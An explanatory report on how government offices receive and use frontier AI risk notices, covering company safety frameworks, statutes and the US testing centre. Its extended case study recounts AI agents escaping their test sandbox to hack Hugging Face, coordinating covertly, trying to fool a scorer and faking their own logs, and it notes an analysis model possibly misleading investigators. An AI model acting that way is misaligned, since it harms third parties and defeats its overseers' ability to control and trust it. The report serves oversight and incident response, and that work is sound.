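# Government offices that receive frontier AI risk notices, and whether they can use them

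## What governments are told about frontier AI risks, and by whom

A frontier developer is a company, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, that trains AI models at or near the limit of what such models can do. To define this more precisely, most lawmakers count the arithmetic operations used to train a model. California sets its threshold at 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", its term for the danger of very large-scale harm.

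Frontier AI developers now report some of what they find in their own models to governments, partly because laws require it and partly by choice. Here, "risk notice" means any report from a developer to a government about a dangerous capability, a risk assessment or an incident. The designated recipient is the office that a law, an agreement or an official statement names to receive these notices.

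Governments want notices because companies hold most of the evidence. Anyone can try a released product, but outsiders can't try a model that is still in training or that only the company's staff use. Officials learn about such a model from what the company tells them or from what it lets a government tester find out.

### Four kinds of notice

A developer gives advance notice of a dangerous capability when it tells a government office about the capability while the model is still in-house. For example, its tests might show that an unreleased model can find unknown flaws in well-protected software and write working attacks on them without step-by-step human guidance. In *Path to Astra*, a post of 1 September 2026, OpenAI judged that its model Astra roughly fitted this description and made it the first model at the "Critical" level of the company's own cybersecurity scale. OpenAI published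 that finding, whereas an advance notice goes to a government office and can include details that would help an attacker if they were made public.

An incident report comes after something has gone wrong, such as the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) or its operators losing control of it. eWeek's *Anthropic Backs SB 53*, written while California's frontier AI law was still a bill, gives both examples and the reporting deadlines of 15 days, or 24 hours in urgent cases. California, New York and Illinois call the events that must be reported "critical safety incidents", while the EU AI Act has its own category, "serious incidents". The definitions differ, so the same event may have to be reported in one place but not in another.

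Only California requires the third kind of notice, the internal-use risk summary. For example, a company's AI agents might write and run much of its research code months before any customer sees the model. The company studies whether those agents could cause a catastrophe, for instance by sabotaging the safety tests of a later model, and sends the state a confidential summary. The company must do this even if nothing has gone wrong and the model is never sold. When Anthropic endorsed the bill in 2025, it listed these summaries among the duties it was accepting.

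Results shared under a testing agreement differ from all of these because a government laboratory gets access to a model before release, runs its own tests, and trades findings with the developer. In August 2026, when OpenAI first suspected that Astra might reach the Critical level, it said it would work with "relevant government agencies" to test the model. Under such an agreement, an agency doesn't rely entirely on the company's account, though the company still controls which model it hands over, when, and with which safeguards switched off.

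### Statutes, agreements and company promises

A developer may send a notice under a statute, a voluntary agreement with a government, or its own safety framework. Which of these applies matters most when the developer would rather not send the notice.

Reporting laws name the recipient and usually set a deadline, and companies can't opt out. Under California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, incident reports go to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, according to a guide to frontier AI rules by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. The EU AI Act, New York's RAISE Act and an Illinois law also require reporting.

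The US and UK centres that test frontier models work under voluntary agreements, in which a company and a government body decide together what to share. Such an agreement can cover more than a statute, since a company may hand over an unreleased model that no law requires it to show. But the company can choose to stop sharing.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer lists the capabilities it considers dangerous and the safeguards it will apply when a model acquires them. Some developers also promise in their frameworks to notify a government, but they can change that promise themselves. Anthropic put five versions of its framework into effect between 24 February and 8 July 2026.

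These sources overlap. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from GovAI, a British research centre on AI governance, describes company frameworks as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares state and foreign rules and similarly finds that the state bills that became law were the modest ones that mirrored what companies already did.

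The law in turn affects the frameworks. SB 53 requires every large frontier developer to publish a framework and binds the company to the commitments in it. According to METR, a developer that breaks them can face a fine of up to one million dollars per violation. Whether a commitment is legally binding therefore depends on which document contains it. Anthropic and OpenAI each keep one document for legal duties and another for voluntary policy. Anthropic's are the Frontier Compliance Framework and the Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described in December 2025 as remaining "our voluntary safety policy". OpenAI's are the Frontier Governance Framework and the Preparedness Framework, respectively.

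### What the frameworks promise governments

Anthropic's voluntary policy, Google's framework and OpenAI's governance framework do not commit the companies to notify any named government office.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in force since 8 July, does not commit the company to notifying any government body. Anthropic promises to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, and to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that a model in internal use poses certain risks well beyond those it has already analysed in public. Governments can read these publications, as anyone can. Anthropic gives fuller versions to its board, its Long-Term Benefit Trust (a body that oversees the company) and, in some cases, outside reviewers. The closest thing to a notice clause concerns models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to create new chemical or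 biological weapons. For that case, Anthropic promises to identify the most worrying routes to such a weapon, draft policy recommendations for detecting and responding to them, and share both with "policymakers", without specifying which ones.

The policy used to go further. *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies' safety practices by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, quotes an earlier commitment by Anthropic to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protection than ASL-2, the company's second safety level. The commitment didn't name the office, but it set a clear trigger and said Anthropic "will" notify the government. Anthropic has since removed the clause, most likely in the comprehensive rewrite of February 2026, because the changelog entries for the four later versions don't mention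 it.

The loss matters in practice because models that need protections at the next level up, ASL-3, would have met the old condition. Anthropic now promises to maintain those protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. In its December 2025 post, Anthropic had welcomed SB 53 partly because a law stops companies from abandoning transparency practices "quietly later". No law required the notice clause, so Anthropic was free to drop it. The company can still share such findings with officials under an agreement or by choice.

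Google still has a clause. In version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April, the company "aims" to share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities". It lists what that might include:

- the characteristics of the model that bear on the risk
- the design and results of its evaluations, with any robustness tests
- its plans for reducing the risk

Google sets demanding conditions for sharing information with governments. The model must have reached a Critical Capability Level, Google's term for a capability that could bring heightened risk of severe harm without precautions. It must also pose an "unmitigated and material risk to overall public safety". Sharing must also help make frontier AI safer, and is subject to confidentiality and the protection of proprietary information.

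The word "unmitigated" limits when the commitment applies. Under Google's process, a model at a critical level for misuse goes to outside users only after the company judges that its safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. A model could therefore become able to give serious help with cyberattacks, pass that internal review and go on sale without triggering the clause. The clause mostly covers models that Google holds back or uses only in-house, and releases whose safeguards later fail. It is of little use to an office that wants to know when a capability first appears. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google had carried the commitment over from version 2.0 of the framework to version 3.0, and the sentence is the same in version 3.1.

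OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 to show how it meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Under the framework, staff triage and investigate each possible incident, then decide whether it meets the legal criteria for external reporting. If it does, OpenAI promises to report it to "appropriate authorities" within the required deadlines. The company will also consider whether other outreach is advisable, including under voluntary commitments.

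That passage doesn't mention an office, but another part of the document identifies the companies a recipient can expect to hear from. OpenAI OpCo LLC is responsible for compliance in the United States under the California law, and OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible under the EU's code of practice. Because OpenAI designates this document as its framework under SB 53, its commitments carry legal force in California. The reporting sentence still adds little, because it only promises to send reports that the law already requires. It also lets the company make the first decision about whether an event is reportable. Any law that relies on developers to report their own incidents has this weakness, and an office can correct for it only if it has another way to learn about incidents.

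OpenAI's voluntary Preparedness Framework covers model capabilities. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute found no commitment by OpenAI to notify a government when a model crosses a danger threshold. That finding may soon be out of date, because Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was revising the framework after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

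The Institute found no such commitment at Meta or xAI either. It recorded standing points of contact with government agencies for only one company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, which described a 24-hour communication protocol in a survey response. Several American companies have agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, to share information with one another about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, but governments are not part of that agreement.

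Someone who has to file a notice will therefore not find the address in these frameworks. It stands in the statute or the agreement.

### The federal reporting rule of 2023

For a little over a year, the United States had a national reporting rule under Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president demand information from industry, in directing the Commerce Department to require reports from companies developing the largest models. The threshold was 10^26 training operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data such as DNA. Companies had to report their training plans, the measures protecting a model from theft, who held its weights, and the results of red-team tests, in which testers act as attackers or look for dangerous behaviour. Anyone who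 owned a very large computing cluster had to report it too.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it had used these powers to compel the first reports. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent regulation requiring quarterly filings. The rule never became final, and it lapsed when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term.

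Unlike the state laws that came later, the order required companies to give a federal department their test results on an ongoing basis, whether or not anything had gone wrong. California's SB 53 kept the order's training threshold of 10^26 operations, but it asks for incident reports and summaries about internal use, and leaves companies to disclose a new model's dangerous capabilities largely in their published reports. Since the order was repealed, no general federal rule has required developers to hand over test results, and federal testers get them by agreement.

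The state duties may not be permanent. CSIS notes that the US government's stated goal is a federal framework that can pre-empt state laws.

### Where notices go today

- **United States (federal):** the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which tests frontier models and was until 2025 the AI Safety Institute. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Agreement.
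- **United Kingdom:** the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Agreement.
- **European Union:** the EU AI Office, part of the European Commission. Law, under the EU AI Act.
- **California:** the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). Law, under SB 53.
- **New York:** an office inside the State Department of Financial Services (DFS). Law, under the RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.
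- **Illinois:** the state recipient of critical safety incident reports. Law, under the state's own frontier AI statute.

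## What an office must do to use a notice

A statute or an agreement can name an office as the recipient of risk notices without giving it the means to do anything with them. To use a notice, an office has to receive it, sort it by urgency, understand it, check it, pass it to someone who can act, and record it for later. These six steps are easiest to see on a real event. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-hosting site Hugging Face. (An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, running commands and using other software as it goes.)

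### The intrusion, date by date

OpenAI was using a set of test tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. It had switched off the filters that stop customers from using its models for such work, and it meant to keep the agents in an isolated environment. Most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and about one in twenty ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells.

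In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face's systems to 11–13 July. The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production server workers, took credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. The Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* reports that Hugging Face dates the compromise to 9–13 July. The dates probably differ because Hugging Face counts the days an agent spent in its systems before the main attack.

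Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself and announced on 16 July that an AI agent had attacked it, without knowing whose agent it was. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the breach had affected its data. OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents on 20 July, told Hugging Face the same day and went public on 21 July. Two reports followed on 26 August, a 37-page one from OpenAI and a 91-page one from an outside investigation (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026). METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, carried out the outside investigation at OpenAI's invitation, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out its findings.

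The reports also showed that OpenAI had seen trouble weeks earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarised the reports as showing that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs.

| Date (2026) | Who knew what | What an office could have done if it had heard that day |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff traced suspicious network activity to agents in a cyber test and let the test run on. | Ask why the test was continuing and which systems the agents had reached. |
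| 5 July | OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator control of an internal system, and took that system offline. | Press for an outside review before cyber tests resumed on 7 July. Warn other developers that run similar tests. |
| 11–13 July | Hugging Face had an intruder and cut off its access on 13 July. OpenAI did not know. | Help Hugging Face contain the attack, as with any other live break-in. |
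| 16 July | The public knew that an AI agent had attacked Hugging Face, but not who ran it. | Ask each frontier developer whether its agents had been running attack tests that week. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence that the agents were its own. | Confirm this with Hugging Face, ask OpenAI to shut the models down and preserve its records, and find out which other services the agents had touched. |
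| 21 July | The public had OpenAI's outline of events. | Ask for what the outline left out, such as the number of agents and the earlier alerts. |
| 26 August | Both reports were out. | Compare the two accounts and change its own questions for the next case. |

The table assumes that somebody files a notice. Nobody would have filed one on 27 June, because OpenAI's staff had judged the event too minor to stop a test. The better chance for a notice came on 5 July, when the company knew that its agents had taken over an internal system and the main attack on Hugging Face was still six days away. We can only guess whether a question from an official would have changed anything, though OpenAI acknowledges that "some early signals" could have triggered an earlier response.

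### Receiving it

An office needs a published address, a secure way to receive documents, and a person who confirms that the notice has arrived. Security matters more here than with most government filings. On 21 July OpenAI was still working with a software supplier to fix a flaw that OpenAI's agents had used. A full notice written that week would have described the flaw and perhaps listed stolen credentials. An office that accepted it by ordinary email, or let the whole agency open it, would have risked exposing that information.

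Failure at this step is hard to notice because the company has a record of sending a notice, while the people who should act on it have never heard of it. It is even harder to spot when different agencies each have only part of the information. Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* reports that Hugging Face went to the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. In Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company had told law enforcement and other government authorities about the incident, but did not name them. An unnamed source in the same article said OpenAI's contact with the US government began as soon as it learned of the breach.

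A victim's report and a developer's report about the same event can go to different officials. In this case the two companies matched them without help. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored, asked Hugging Face about them, and learned that Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the attack. If either company had been less willing to talk, someone in government would have needed both reports to make the match.

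### Sorting it by urgency

OpenAI's monitoring tools raised alerts on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, all weekend dates. The first two days of the main attack also fell on a weekend. An office that reads its inbox only from Monday to Friday would have started late each time. Offices therefore need someone on duty at all hours to sort notices, or at least someone on call by phone.

An office also needs criteria that work before anyone gets hurt. Many reporting laws set their thresholds by the harm done. California's emergency services office, for example, told lawmakers that the event "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. Such a threshold determines whether a company must file, but it is a poor guide to how quickly an official should read a notice filed voluntarily. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, legal researchers Arnold and Llerena cite the incident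 as evidence that the reporting duties themselves need to improve.

OpenAI's own sorting went wrong. On 27 June its responders already knew that agents in the test were leaving each other messages and using an internal service to reach other parts of the network, but they advised that nobody needed to stop the run. A week later the company treated the takeover of that service as a security incident, closed the holes it had found and went back to testing. OpenAI says its incident response leaders did not understand at the time what it meant that the agents were talking to one another.

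The company has since promised a set of triggers for escalation, based on how serious the behaviour is. They include attempts to get around boundaries, unauthorised coordination between agents, and getting past another company's security controls. A government office could use the same triggers to decide when to wake somebody up. The events of 27 June, two weeks before the main attack, would have met the first two.

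A sorting system is working badly if every notice gets the same label, or if staff search the queue for a notice because they read about the event in the news.

### Understanding it

A security specialist would have recognised most of what happened at Hugging Face, including the stolen credentials, the initial access to one machine and the movement to others. Working out what to conclude about the models is harder. For that, an office needs people who can read evaluation results and know how developers run tests.

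An official who missed the detail that OpenAI had switched off its safety filters might conclude that a product on sale was attacking companies by itself, while one who gave it too much weight might dismiss the event as a laboratory oddity. OpenAI reports that the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure can drop more than a hundredfold when they run with the settings and instructions used in ChatGPT. That offers some reassurance to ChatGPT's customers, but none about the company's internal testing, where the agents ran without those protections and the attack began.

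An office also needs to know whether the test tasks could be solved honestly. ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken in the way the task demands. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually been given impossible tasks. An official who knows this will ask the developer how many of its other tests contain tasks with no honest solution.

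The company's first explanation may also be wrong, even if offered in good faith. In its post of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described models so fixed on solving ExploitGym that they broke into Hugging Face to get the test solutions. Five weeks later, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The first explanation would call for guarding the test solutions, while the second would give an official reason to doubt other test results as well, including those that developers send to governments as evidence of safety.

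An office without this expertise will tend to classify such a notice as an ordinary hack and close the case once everyone has changed their passwords.

### Checking it

The outside investigation is the best public measure of how much work checking takes. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, carried it out. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July and spent six days at its premises over three visits, the last on 15–16 August, writing and revising between visits. The investigation took 18 person-days on site and four weeks from agreement to publication.

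The investigators found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions, often millions of words or word fragments long, and 1.2 million message board entries. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

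The investigators couldn't read that much in six days, so they handed most of the reading to AI agents. They used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI supplied free. OpenAI also raised their rate limit on its models tenfold. The analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues caught it making errors and siding with the agents whose transcripts it was reading, and they write that they can't rule out that it misled them on purpose.

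A government office using AI to investigate an incident would first run into the models' safety filters. OpenAI's cyber filters initially hindered the investigators, and the company had to give them an unfiltered version. According to Business Standard, guardrails on proprietary models also blocked Hugging Face's requests during its own forensic work, so it turned to a Chinese model. An office that plans to use AI in investigations should arrange unfiltered access before it has a case.

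The first batch of evidence was a poor sample. On the first visit, the investigators worked with a selection that grew from about 80 transcripts to about 285, and they received the full message board late on the last day. OpenAI later estimated that those transcripts held only about 30% of the agents' relevant activity. The investigators estimated that the set OpenAI provided for the third visit held a bit over 90%. They did not learn until that visit that agents had faked some entries in their own records, in at least 96 transcripts. The fakes they found were small tests, but an office that closed the file after the first package would have missed them.

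OpenAI and the investigators also agreed on limits. The scope was 18 days, from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the data came from 7 July onwards. The investigators took on seven questions:

- which models took part
- what instructions the agents had
- what they did
- how they reasoned
- whether they hid their actions
- whether they worked together
- whether the design of the test contributed

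They agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security compromise extended, or how well the company investigated the incident and planned its repairs. The scope also excluded whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

A regulator would want most of what they left out. The period began a month after a team at OpenAI first noticed an agent using the internet without permission, and it ended six days before agents gained deeper control of the company's own systems on 19 July. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, told Mission Local that it was still an open question "what OpenAI knew and when the company knew it". METR had earlier argued for investigations that trace misbehaviour back to its causes in training, and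 acknowledged that a full one could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

The investigators had no power to demand anything. OpenAI decided which of the data they requested to hand over, and it could remove any non-public information from their text. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage. They say they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their judgement calls. An office that depends on voluntary access would have the same worry, while one with a legal right to documents would not.

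An office can have the legal power it needs and still lack the staff to use it. An office with five staff able to do this work would have had more than half of them working on one event for most of August, and it would have had to pay the $400,000 itself or take the money from the company it was examining. An agency that handles AI notices alongside unrelated duties may well have nobody who can do the work.

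An office can do some checks quickly. It became fairly clear within a day that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were OpenAI's, because the two companies compared credentials and found OpenAI's server address in Hugging Face's evidence. An office can call the victim and ask. It can also ask the developer METR's basic questions, such as which models took part and which safeguards were on, and request documents to support the answers. But finding out how the agents had behaved took three specialists a month, and their work left the reasons for that behavior largely unexplained.

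### Passing it on

Most of the people who could act usefully in July worked outside government. Hugging Face could change its credentials, and a software supplier could fix its product. Four other services could close the accounts that the agents had entered using exposed credentials. OpenAI could shut the models down. It reported by 23 July that it had stopped all work on the family of research models involved, then found and shut down one more version on 29 July.

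Before a notice arrives, an office needs a list of contacts and clear permission to share notices with them. Developers mark much of what they send as confidential. Even staff who understand a notice cannot pass it on if the office's rules forbid sharing such material with a victim, another agency or a foreign counterpart. The office also needs a contact with authority over the developer, in case the company does not stop on its own.

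*White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment and hacked Hugging Face* (Revell, 2026) reports that the White House was following the incident by 23 July, within two days of OpenAI's announcement. Information moved less well elsewhere. On 31 July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking for a briefing. Members of Congress often go straight to a company, so the letter doesn't prove that no agency had briefed them. But when this step fails, the people who oversee the matter tend to ask the company for facts that a government office may already hold.

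### Recording it

The facts of a case keep changing after the office has dealt with it. In July an unnamed source told reporters that three OpenAI models had taken part in the attack, but OpenAI reported two in August. On 28 July the company said it had found only a few other cases in which its models had used exposed credentials. By 25 September it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. Some of the websites involved belonged to governments. The company had first treated the intrusion mainly as a security problem, but by then attributed it to models "resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks".

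A useful record keeps each version of a notice with its date, so that a later reader can see what the company claimed and when. To be searchable, it also needs consistent fields, such as the kind of test, the safeguards in force and how the developer found out.

Keeping a notice on file helps an office when a later case arises. If an office had held a notice of the 5 July compromise, its staff could have checked their records when Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an unknown AI agent had attacked it. They could have looked up which developers' agents had recently broken out of their limits during cyber tests, and called OpenAI four days before the company made the connection itself.

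Without a record of earlier incidents, an office cannot tell whether a new one is a repeat. OpenAI researchers told Wijk and colleagues that the models had been making unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have reportedly done the same. After the July attack, KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* found that nobody in Sacramento or Washington could say how often models in development had gone rogue at companies that chose not to mention it.

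## The US centre for testing frontier models

A frontier developer that wants to warn the US federal government about a model would normally start with CAISSI, which is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST is the part of the Commerce Department that develops measurement methods and voluntary technical standards. CAISSI's staff test models and write guidance for developers, which is also voluntary.

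### Three names since 2023

The Biden administration founded the centre in 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, to lead federal work on AI safety and trust. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Officials said dropping "safety" reflected a shift towards innovation and standards, according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick also updated the mandate to focus more on national security risks and foreign AI, according to the Washington think tank IFP's estimate of the centre's running costs.

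The testing work continued after that change. At a congressional hearing in January 2026, Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who wants to make the centre permanent, said the two versions had "many of the same functions". Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told the same hearing that the centre should focus on standards. An office that worked mainly on standards could write good guidance on AI incidents, but it wouldn't need the staff or computers required to investigate one.

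The centre changed its name for the second time in autumn 2026. President Trump had begun calling AI "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, and by mid-October the centre had its present name. The visible changes are mostly in wording, since NIST already described the centre in May as industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing commercial AI. The centre's web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses the same phrase about "SI systems".

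The page lists six duties, and receiving incident reports is not one of them. Staff are to develop security guidelines, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may threaten national security. They also compare American and foreign systems, look for hidden flaws in models from adversary countries, and represent the United States abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of its technology.

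The mandate directs evaluators to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. This clearly covers a finding that a model can guide a beginner through making a nerve agent, as well as an attack like the one on Hugging Face. It is less clear what the centre should do with a report that a company's agents hid messages from their operators but didn't break into anything. The mandate mentions "covert, malicious behavior" only under the duty that covers adversaries' systems.

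### What the testing agreements provide

The institute signed its first testing agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST's release of 5 May 2026, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that the centre had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. It didn't name the earlier partners, but OpenAI and Anthropic were the two that had already signed.

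Under the agreements, the centre can test models before and after public release. By May its staff had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased advanced models. Developers "frequently" supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed. This lets staff measure what a user could get if the model's refusals failed, rather than mostly measuring the refusals themselves. A model that refuses to discuss nerve agents, for example, may still be able to explain how to make them.

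Staff from other agencies can join the tests. They also give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce. The centre convenes this group of officials from across government who work on AI and national security. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, so an official can compare a model's answers with weapons information that the developer isn't cleared to see.

All of this depends on the developer's consent. The centre has no legal power to make a company provide:

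- a particular model, or any model by a particular date
- the records of an incident, such as the logs of what its agents did
- a delay to a release, or a change to the model
- a warning that something has gone wrong

NIST says the agreements support "information-sharing" and "voluntary product improvements", and its release doesn't mention a duty to report incidents. A company that has signed has people at the centre it can call, but its promise to share information is not a duty to report incidents. Companies that haven't signed may not have those contacts. Meta, for example, was not among the developers in either announcement.

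Agreements that focus on testing before release can also miss models a company uses only in-house, such as the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

In May, the Commerce Department took down the section of its website that described the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's mid-2026 analysis *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

### Staff, money and leadership

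NIST's release and web page don't give a headcount. According to Transformer, the UK's equivalent has more than three times as many staff. IFP estimates the full cost of one technical employee at about $350,000 a year. At that rate, $10 million would pay for roughly 28 people if the centre spent it on nothing else. Staff on loan from other agencies would add to that number, and computing costs would reduce it.

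According to Transformer, observers widely regard the staff the centre does have as some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead work at OpenAI on model alignment (getting models to do what their developers intend).

Published figures for the centre's budget differ. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) gives $10 million a year, while IFP and Transformer give about $15 million. The lower figure is what Congress appropriated for fiscal year 2026. The higher one adds half of a $10 million loan that the centre was to spend over fiscal years 2025 and 2026. The loan came from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for upgrading government technology. The difference also explains why one account puts the UK institute's budget at eight times the centre's and another at almost six times. The period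 the loan was meant to cover ended with fiscal year 2026 on 30 September, so $10 million is probably the better guide to the centre's current budget.

The centre's leadership changed repeatedly in 2026. Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became director in April, but the White House removed him four days into the job, which Transformer attributes partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported his departure on 21 July, the day OpenAI told the public that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. In November, the Associated Press reported that the centre still had no permanent director and that other people had left, without saying how many.

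The centre's director has to decide whether to call a company's chief executive, ask another agency to act, or take half the staff off their planned work. An acting director who also runs NIST can make those decisions, but has less time to learn the details.

### A chemistry test built with Scale AI

On 28 October 2026, Scale AI, a company that builds tests for AI models, published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark (a standard set of questions or tasks for comparing models). It was the first benchmark from a research agreement between Scale and the centre, announced in February 2025. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry when Scale asked which area of national security to start with.

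The DualChem benchmark has 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and the procedures for making them. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with PhD-level knowledge checked them. The questions are realistic, and their answers could serve a good or a bad purpose. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale and worked alongside the centre, gave the example of a question about synthesising a protein, where the same process could yield a useful or a dangerous material. Earlier benchmarks had mostly used openly harmful requests, which models learn to refuse.

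Scale ran about 30 frontier models on it. They answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best model scored about 67%. They were worse at judging risk, and often disagreed with the experts about how dangerous a question was. Even when a model recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose, it usually answered. The researchers had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

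If a developer's notice reports that its next model is much better at chemical synthesis, the centre could test that model on DualChem's 600 questions and compare its score with those of 30 other models, without relying on the developer's own test. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, said the company kept the questions away from the models so that the results could be trusted. A model that has been trained on a test's questions can score well without having the skill.

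Sehwag said the researchers wanted to know how much a beginner could gain from using a model. But FedScoop's account gives no score for beginners working without AI or for professional chemists, and an official would need both to judge how worrying 67% is. Answering questions is also easier than making a chemical in a laboratory. It is unclear how much of the work the centre did. Scale contributed experience in building tests, while the government contributed its knowledge of the risks and its ability to bring people together. The first benchmark appeared 20 months after the two announced their partnership.

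The centre's own evaluations of Chinese models are better evidence of what its staff can do alone. Staff found significant security vulnerabilities in DeepSeek's models and published another DeepSeek evaluation on 1 May 2026. A month later, the administration told the centre to stop publishing.

### The order to stop publishing

In a letter dated 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, responded to reports that the centre had received the order (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He asked Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, then the National Cyber Director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible". The letter cites a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June, whose headline linked the order to growing national-security concerns.

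That reason is plausible, though neither the headline nor the letter states it. A public report that one model is unusually good at breaking into software would show attackers which model to use, and might also show them which defences the testers had beaten. On 2 June, a few days before the report, Trump signed an executive order that directed security agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber skills.

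Budd accepted that the security agencies had a role and praised the National Security Agency's expertise. But he argued that published findings help other researchers and help American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He thought the two bodies could work together. His argument is strongest for models that anyone can download, since attackers can test those themselves. It is weaker for an unreleased American model, where the centre's report might be the first public description of a dangerous capability.

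The order may leave room for that distinction. The centre's web page has an assessment of GLM-5.2, a downloadable model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, a week after the Journal's report. But according to the Associated Press, Congress was asking in August why the centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing, and in November the AP still described publication as halted.

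An office can use a confidential notice without publishing anything, and some developers may be more candid if they know it won't publish. But without published results, state officials who receive a notice about a model can't look up what federal testers found, and outsiders can't judge whether the centre's tests are any good. Developers' own reports don't provide this information either. Transformer found that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute discovered, but none from the US centre. The centre may have found fewer, or it may have shared its findings privately.

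### Reporting to the White House

The White House has also become more involved in managing the centre. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House. They would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, whom Lutnick had invited about six months earlier to help manage the centre. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration decides AI policy.

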